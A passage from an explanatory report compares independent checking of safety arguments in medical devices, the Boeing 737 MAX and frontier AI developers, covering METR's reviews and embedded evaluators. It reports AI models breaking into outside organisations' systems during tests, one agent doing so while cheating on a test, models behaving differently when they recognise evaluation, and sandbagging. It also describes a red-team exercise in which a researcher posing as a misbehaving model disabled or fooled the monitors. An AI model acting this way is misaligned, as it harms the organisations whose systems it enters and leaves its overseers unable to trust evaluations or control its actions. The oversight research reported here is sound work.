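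The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, and that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one.

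The ruling fits the wording of the directive, but the duty it describes works badly against a competent fraud. The notified body has to search only once it has evidence of a problem, and a manufacturer can keep it from finding that evidence by hiding its drums before every visit. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. In October 2018 France's highest civil court quashed the reversal and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to assess a quality system, not to test implants. The courts disagreed on roughly whether TÜV Rheinland should still have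 noticed something wrong, which could be so even if both claims were true.

The EU changed the checker's duties in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which applied from May 2021. Under the procedure based on a quality system:

- The notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year, and must also arrive unannounced at least once every five years.
- During an unannounced audit it must test a sample of devices, or of the production process, against the approved documents.
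- For the highest risk class it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities made or bought match the number of finished devices.
- As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend the audits of one manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The other members of the team need only rotate "at appropriate intervals".

The requirement to compare quantities fits the PIP case so closely that it could have been based on the company's invoices. The five-year interval is weaker than the European Commission's non-binding 2013 recommendation, which asked for unannounced audits at least every three years. But PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland for more than a decade, so even one surprise visit every five years would have given the auditors two chances to find the drums. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

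### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

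Boeing wrote the safety assessments for the MAX and the certification plans, which set out how it would show that the design met the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was responsible for checking this work, but Boeing employees did much of the checking on its behalf. US law has long let the FAA delegate such work, and the agency had authorised a unit of Boeing staff to approve designs for it. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020), the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to the unit by November 2016.

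The main argument for delegation, as Rushby reported, is that employees know the company's systems better than outsiders can. The FAA is also supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical parts for its own engineers, which requires it to know which parts those are.

#### An assessment of an earlier design

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It worked only if the sensor showed a steep angle and the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one sensor could now trigger the system. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again a few seconds later.

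How carefully a manufacturer must protect a system depends on how bad its failure would be.

| Rating of the failure | How often it may happen |
|---|---|
| Major | At most about once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | At most about once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | At most about once in a billion flight hours, and never because of a single fault |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counter it with the usual controls. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might fail to respond, the rating would have been "catastrophic", and the rules would have forbidden a design in which one broken sensor could cause such an activation.

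Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the failure that would cause the movement, a broken angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off other warnings. On the Lion Air flight, the control column shook from take-off, messages warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crash. As with the quiet room in the invented study of nurses, the test's measurements were correct but its conditions left out what makes the task hard.

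#### What the regulator knew

The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. The people with the authority to object were therefore assessing a milder version of the system than the one on the aircraft.

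The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), which included the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification plans for it were adequate. Information about the system was scattered over several documents. The FAA had at first kept the assessment work for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

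Pilots knew even less about MCAS, because a Boeing technical pilot had asked the FAA to leave it out of the flight manual. The FAA agreed while it still believed that the system activated only at the edge of normal flight. Boeing wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

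In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published the harshest account. It reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

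A survey of perceptions doesn't show that anyone approved something unsafe because of pressure. Not every inquiry blamed delegation, either. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and recommended keeping it. The committee based this partly on American aviation's safety record, which is fair evidence about the system as a whole but doesn't explain why the FAA's engineers assessed the wrong version of MCAS.

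A lack of information can't explain the FAA's conduct after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a reminder to pilots while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

#### The 2020 law and the return of some delegation

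The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilot.
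- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA must approve each employee who does delegated work, and give these employees an adviser inside the agency.
- Managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties.

These provisions address MCAS fairly directly, but they do less about the employees' conflict of interest, since Boeing still pays and promotes them. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order of layoffs. Froome's test of whether a searching assessment helps or harms the assessor's career would be useful here.

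In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. This was a failure of a different kind of check. The design was sound, but the aircraft did not match it, so better review of safety assessments would not have prevented the accident.

The FAA controls this second kind of check by issuing an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June 2025. The FAA said that sharing the certificates would free its inspectors to watch production more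 closely. The alternating weeks also let the FAA, if it chooses, compare the defects that the two groups of inspectors find on similar aircraft.

### Three faults with different remedies

The Nimrod's checkers had the safety case but did not read its argument, even though its most serious defect was visible in the status of its hazards. More independence would not have helped, because QinetiQ, the adviser, was already a separate company from BAE. The process lacked any proof that QinetiQ had done the work, such as a written list of questions on each report or a signature beside each open hazard.

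TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and design file, but the danger was in the implants' gel. Reading the documents more carefully would not have exposed the fraud. That required a laboratory test, a comparison with the accounts or a surprise visit. The checker's independence from the manufacturer matters a good deal for this kind of fault, because a company will not expose its own fraud.

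The FAA had the engineers, the legal power to refuse certification and, through delegation, people inside Boeing who knew the facts. But the people who needed to know about the change to MCAS were not told, partly because Boeing did not send the documents and partly because the FAA's own flight-test staff and certification engineers did not share what they knew. A rule that any change to a safety-critical system reopens its assessment would have addressed this. It would not have worked against PIP, which did not intend to report its change of gel.

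Each example involved more than one fault. The Nimrod's safety case also described a fire suppression system that did not exist, so its checkers needed to inspect the aircraft as well as read the documents. Boeing's assumption about pilots was in documents that the FAA saw, and FAA engineers could have questioned it without knowing about the 2016 change.

In all three cases, a fairly cheap physical check would have shown that the paperwork was wrong. Someone could have looked for the fire extinguisher in the bay, analysed the gel in one implant, or put ordinary pilots in a simulator that reproduced a broken sensor and all the alarms it triggers. These checks seem obvious now because the inquiries have shown where to look. An assessor in 2004 or 2016 had hundreds of claims to choose from and could not have tested them all.

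The cases also can't show how often independent checking fails. They are famous because people were harmed, and nobody has counted the hazards that assessors caught in other aircraft and implants, or the unsafe products that reviewers kept off the market. Even a very good system of checking would allow a few similar disasters over several decades.

These three failures are even weaker evidence about safety cases in particular. Only the Nimrod had a full safety case, with an argument that the whole aircraft was acceptably safe. PIP submitted a quality system and a design file, and Boeing submitted assessments and showed compliance with specific rules. An explicit argument might have made Boeing's assumption about pilots easier to notice and challenge, as supporters of safety cases would expect. But the Nimrod's safety case contained an explicit false claim about fire suppression, and nobody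 challenged it.

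## Who checks the safety arguments of AI developers today?

AI developers write their own safety arguments and mostly choose who checks them. The most detailed published checks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Government institutes also test some models under voluntary agreements. Both have less power than FDA reviewers, who can keep an infusion pump off the market.

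### The proposals of 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed that developers write the case, to help companies and regulators decide whether a system is safe to train and deploy. They described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- Inability: the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: the system might be capable of it, but the developer's safeguards would prevent it.
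- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developer intends.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe. This is for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.

A developer can support an inability argument largely by testing, much as a pump maker measures flow. Trustworthiness is harder to show because it concerns what a system would do in untested situations. As their models improve, developers will need arguments that are harder to support.

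In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) also gave the developer the job of writing the safety case. They thought safety cases could be useful in both government regulation and companies' self-regulation, so the reviewer might be a public authority or somebody the developer picks. They acknowledged the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. The morphine pump's safety case could rely on the pump being used in a hospital ward, but Buhl and colleagues pointed out that many people will use a typical AI system in open-ended ways.

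Other researchers have started writing templates, such as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an "inability argument" that a model isn't capable enough to carry out harmful cyberattacks. Britain began to require safety cases for oil platforms more than thirty years ago, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI "nascent".

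### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own safety policy. The reports are structured like safety cases, though they are not called that. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) bases its argument on eight claims. The main claims fit the 2024 categories fairly well.

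| Anthropic's claim, paraphrased | Kind of argument |
|---|---|
| The models probably can't do much harm without being noticed. | Inability |
| The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. | Trustworthiness |
| Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. | Trustworthiness |
| If known misalignment, or hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts, did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably limit it. | Control |
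| If hidden misalignment affected everything a model does, safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm. | Control |
| Anthropic has considered the threats that matter. | Completeness |

Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment, so its argument depends heavily on the claim that this kind is very unlikely. It supports that claim with four sub-claims. Two judge hidden misalignment "unlikely", one based on experience with earlier Claude models and the other on Anthropic's assessment of the current ones. The other two judge it "somewhat unlikely", one based on experiments with deliberately bad training and the other on how Anthropic trained the current models.

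Four moderately good reasons can add up to a very good one if they would fail from different causes. But if Claude models can often tell when they are being tested, and behave better when they can, Anthropic's experience with its earlier models and its assessment of the new ones would both be misleading, just as the wrong specification in Littlewood and Wright's model spoiled two arguments at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the chapter's limitations, along with the chance that important capabilities will appear suddenly as models get bigger.

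The author also decides what the argument covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic did not include cyberattacks among the main threats. He also complained that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic had recorded these defeaters without answering them.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic

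For its first such report, a trial run, Anthropic had different employees write and review the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names its four authors and the two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote a separate internal review. Anthropic published that review together with one by METR, which had seen drafts of the report with and without redactions. Ziegler and Hubinger worked for the same company as the authors, so they would count at best as independent persons under IEC 61508, but readers could at least compare their opinion with the authors'.

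The misalignment chapter of August 2026 contains a review by Claude. A language model may well spot contradictions in a long document, as the experiment with Kelly's four stages suggested. But Claude is a strange choice for judging whether Claude models are trustworthy, because readers could rely on its approval only if the chapter is right, and then they would hardly need it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he notes that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public external review.

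### Two reviews by METR

METR nevertheless reviewed two chapters of the August report. For the misalignment chapter, its reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, but for the chapter on automated research, which assesses how much AI is speeding up AI development, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

| | Misalignment | Automated research |
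|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What METR used | The internal version of the report | The internal version, internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
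| METR's conclusion | Risk is low, with doubts about the method | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR called its misalignment review "relatively lightweight". After hearing from Anthropic, it made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept all of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises the result as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. A reader with only the document can reach that kind of conclusion, but has to take the evidence on trust.

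In the other review, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more specific point. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

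METR based this partly on Anthropic's test scores for all its models, including three that outsiders had never seen. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was a doubling, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is also a doubling, in the middle of that range, so Anthropic and METR could look at the same numbers and honestly disagree about whether the models had reached it.

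Staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken otherwise. Overall progress had only doubled, so if the staff were right, something else must have been holding the research back.

#### What readers can't see

METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Readers can't check this number, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* quotes Anthropic as saying it meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be very useful to a competitor. It also means that the evidence about this risk is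 what the company most wants to keep secret.

METR could freely state its main conclusions, that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but METR admits that readers still have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret it. Other outside experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they don't have access to it.

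Pump makers have trade secrets too, but FDA's reviewers see them before deciding whether the company may sell the pump, so the public needs to trust only the agency's decision. METR doesn't decide whether a developer may release a model, and its review works mainly by persuading people who can't see the evidence.

### Did anything change?

Anthropic changed its text after some of METR's earlier reviews. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, from 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version.

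METR was more critical of the February 2026 chapter on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR published its original review together with an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even in the updated review, METR wrote that it does not think "the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR was criticizing the argument, and the models may still have been safe. Anthropic was free to keep using them, and it published its next report in August.

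The most concrete improvement came almost by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

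The mistake came to light before METR had examined anything. Having to hand over the evidence made Anthropic look at it again, and supporters of safety cases say that writing the argument has a similar effect.

### OpenAI's safety cases and the government testers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also writes safety cases. When it announced a group of outside assessments in November 2026, it described them as "complementing our safety cases" and said they would focus on models during training and internal use. Pump makers don't need a safety argument for the development stage because an unfinished pump can't hurt a patient, but an AI model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal cybersecurity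 test.

An assurance case for a training run must cover a system that is still changing, and the developer needs the case before the run ends. Anthropic's reports describe the models that exist on a given date, so reviewers have something fixed to examine but may be months behind the company's current development.

One of the November assessments gives an idea of what such an argument contains. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

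1. Training did not reward them for working against their developer.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. They have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If they reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If OpenAI can't reliably detect this kind of reasoning, a clean record from internal use may only mean that nobody noticed the attempts. An assessor should therefore settle the fourth claim before relying heavily on the third.

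The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models more than the arguments about them. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement with it and with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes joint attempts to get round its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI also found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

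Government testers have no customers to please and may know things about weapons and espionage that private evaluators don't. But under a voluntary agreement, they need the developer's cooperation to get early access, and they can recommend fixes but not require them.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. An embedded evaluator can follow a model's development and ask about decisions while people still remember them, whereas a conventional tester gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

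The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Later that week Anthropic announced its terms with METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, summarises them. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted text.

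Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first. SecureBio therefore has the least freedom to publish. This may be sensible, because leaks on this subject could be especially dangerous, but it also means that Anthropic could suppress an unfavourable review of the chapter.

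OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work. METR will do two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

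Apollo has published its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

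Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He seems right, since an employee can believe what a colleague says without the company confirming it. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, adds that assessors may have substantive conversations only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that they can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no industry standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

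The published terms cover what evaluators may see and say, but give them no power to stop a training run or delay a release. A METR evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it to the company and then, subject to redaction, to the public. The British defence assessor was in much the same position, but could also take unresolved concerns to the ministry's safety authorities.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

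Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing staff, reading transcripts and studying how the model was trained. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 therefore matters to evaluators, whatever the reason.

The three fired researchers were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Both linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor how its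 models reason. These posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked confidential material, and denied doing so. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and feared OpenAI would use them as an excuse to cut ties with METR.

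OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR five weeks later, so Balesni's fear about METR has not come true so far.

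Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reasons. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee could break the rules on handling them while believing he was only helping an investigation. But when the company both writes those rules and decides who has broken them, other employees may reasonably conclude it is safer to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The three said in their letter that this was already happening. Boeing engineers who checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf had similar worries about reporting any pressure put on them.

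Clearer rules would help both sides. A developer could list in writing what its staff may discuss with a named evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the list. It could also tell the evaluator when it disciplines an employee over what the two of them discussed.

People who write safety documents can have doubts too. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the same period. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough.

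### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can mean that somebody read a document for a few days or that a team spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews. Each higher level gives more confidence and requires more access.

| Level | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, with limited access to private information and a good deal of reliance on what the company says |
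| AAL-2 | Sees much more private information, looks at how the whole company manages risk, and relies less on its statements |
| AAL-3 | Has deep and lasting access, and checks enough independently to detect serious deception by the company |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to work even against a company that is determined to deceive, so that governments could rely on the result in a treaty |

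Brundage and colleagues think AAL-1 roughly matched best practice when they wrote, and they want leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The upper levels need methods that don't fully exist yet.

METR's review of the misalignment chapter seems to belong at AAL-1 or slightly below, since it used a single document. Its work on automated research is closer to AAL-2, since it used interviews and months of internal data. That work was not designed to catch a company that was hiding things. Anthropic supplied the test scores, and METR could hardly have known about an internal model that Anthropic left off the list. A TÜV Rheinland auditor who studied PIP's files was in the same position. Two checks that would have exposed PIP, a surprise visit and a comparison with purchase records, belong to the upper levels of the AAL scale.

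The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor investigated, not whether the system is safe, and an AAL-2 audit may conclude that it isn't. The scale would mainly stop a company from presenting an auditor's quick reading of the company's report as a thorough investigation. An auditor can also have access without being independent, and Brundage and colleagues separately discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit.

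### Evaluators' people and money

METR does not accept payment for its work with AI companies, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Its *Featured Research* page lists the Hugging Face investigation among the work this policy covers. Refusing payment removes one of the pressures that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. METR still needs the companies' permission for access, and a company that disliked its findings could invite a different evaluator next time.

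Donors pay for METR's work instead. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit of this kind. METR will probably have to compete with AI companies for engineers.

Anthropic is also directly paying the consultancy Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if it offended Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

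The teams are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI for four months. In early 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. There are probably more to find, since one or two people found new problems in only three weeks at each company.

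Access also makes evaluators a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An organisation that holds the secrets of several competing developers needs security comparable to theirs, and will have to spend some of its money on it.

### Why AI is harder to check than a pump or an aircraft

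Rushby noted that new generations of airliner arrive 10 or 20 years apart. Anthropic, by contrast, finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. METR's review of the models that existed on 15 July came out 16 weeks later, when the second and third of these already existed. A review of only the models in the report would have been out of date, so METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing in October.

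AI evaluators also have few accepted standards to work from. A pump's assessor can compare its rate of overdoses with that of similar pumps and look up how to test an alarm. An AI evaluator has no agreed number for how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and the thresholds in a risk report are the developer's own. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research in its safety policy between its previous risk report and the August one. It is awkward for an assessor when the company being assessed can change the threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons, though, since a threshold written before anyone has seen the technology is partly a guess.

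One difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a pump, may recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic says in its risk report that its models sometimes noticed they were being evaluated and behaved differently, and that this may happen more often than researchers can detect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model might also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which Anthropic calls sandbagging.

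The arithmetic of the nurses' study shows how badly evaluators could be misled by a model that recognises tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would do something dangerous in 1 of every 100 real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, evaluators would have only a 2 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in 400 of them. Now suppose that it recognises 99 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The rate in testing falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a clean result rises to 96 per cent, almost the same as for a safe model. Running more tests of the same kind would be an expensive way to fix this, so researchers try instead to make tests more realistic, to read the model's reasoning, and to check records of what it did in real use. Those records are inside the developer's systems, which is another reason evaluators want access to them.

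AI developers also hold most of the relevant knowledge. People outside Anthropic could not have estimated its progress accurately from public models alone, because its best models were secret. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data. The scarcity of experts that Nunns and Froome described in older industries is worse in AI, because the developers employ many of the people who could criticise their arguments and own nearly all of the evidence.

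## What do AI laws require of developers and their auditors?

Most AI laws leave developers to write their own safety documents, and few require an outsider to judge whether they are adequate. The table compares the main regimes in the European Union and the United States as of early December 2026. Several are voluntary, not yet in force or only proposed. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to verify AI systems or their developers.

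| Regime | Who writes the safety document | Who checks | What they check | Who pays the checker | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The developer | The developer | The system's documents and the quality system | The developer | The developer must fix the problem before sale |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and AI in regulated products (from December 2027 and August 2028) | The developer | Usually a notified body | The same, with tests if necessary | The developer | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
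| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | The developer | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Evaluators test the model, and the AI Office receives the argument | The developer, if anyone | The AI Office can use its powers under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | An independent auditor | Process: compliance and internal controls | The developer | The state can enforce the law and seek penalties |
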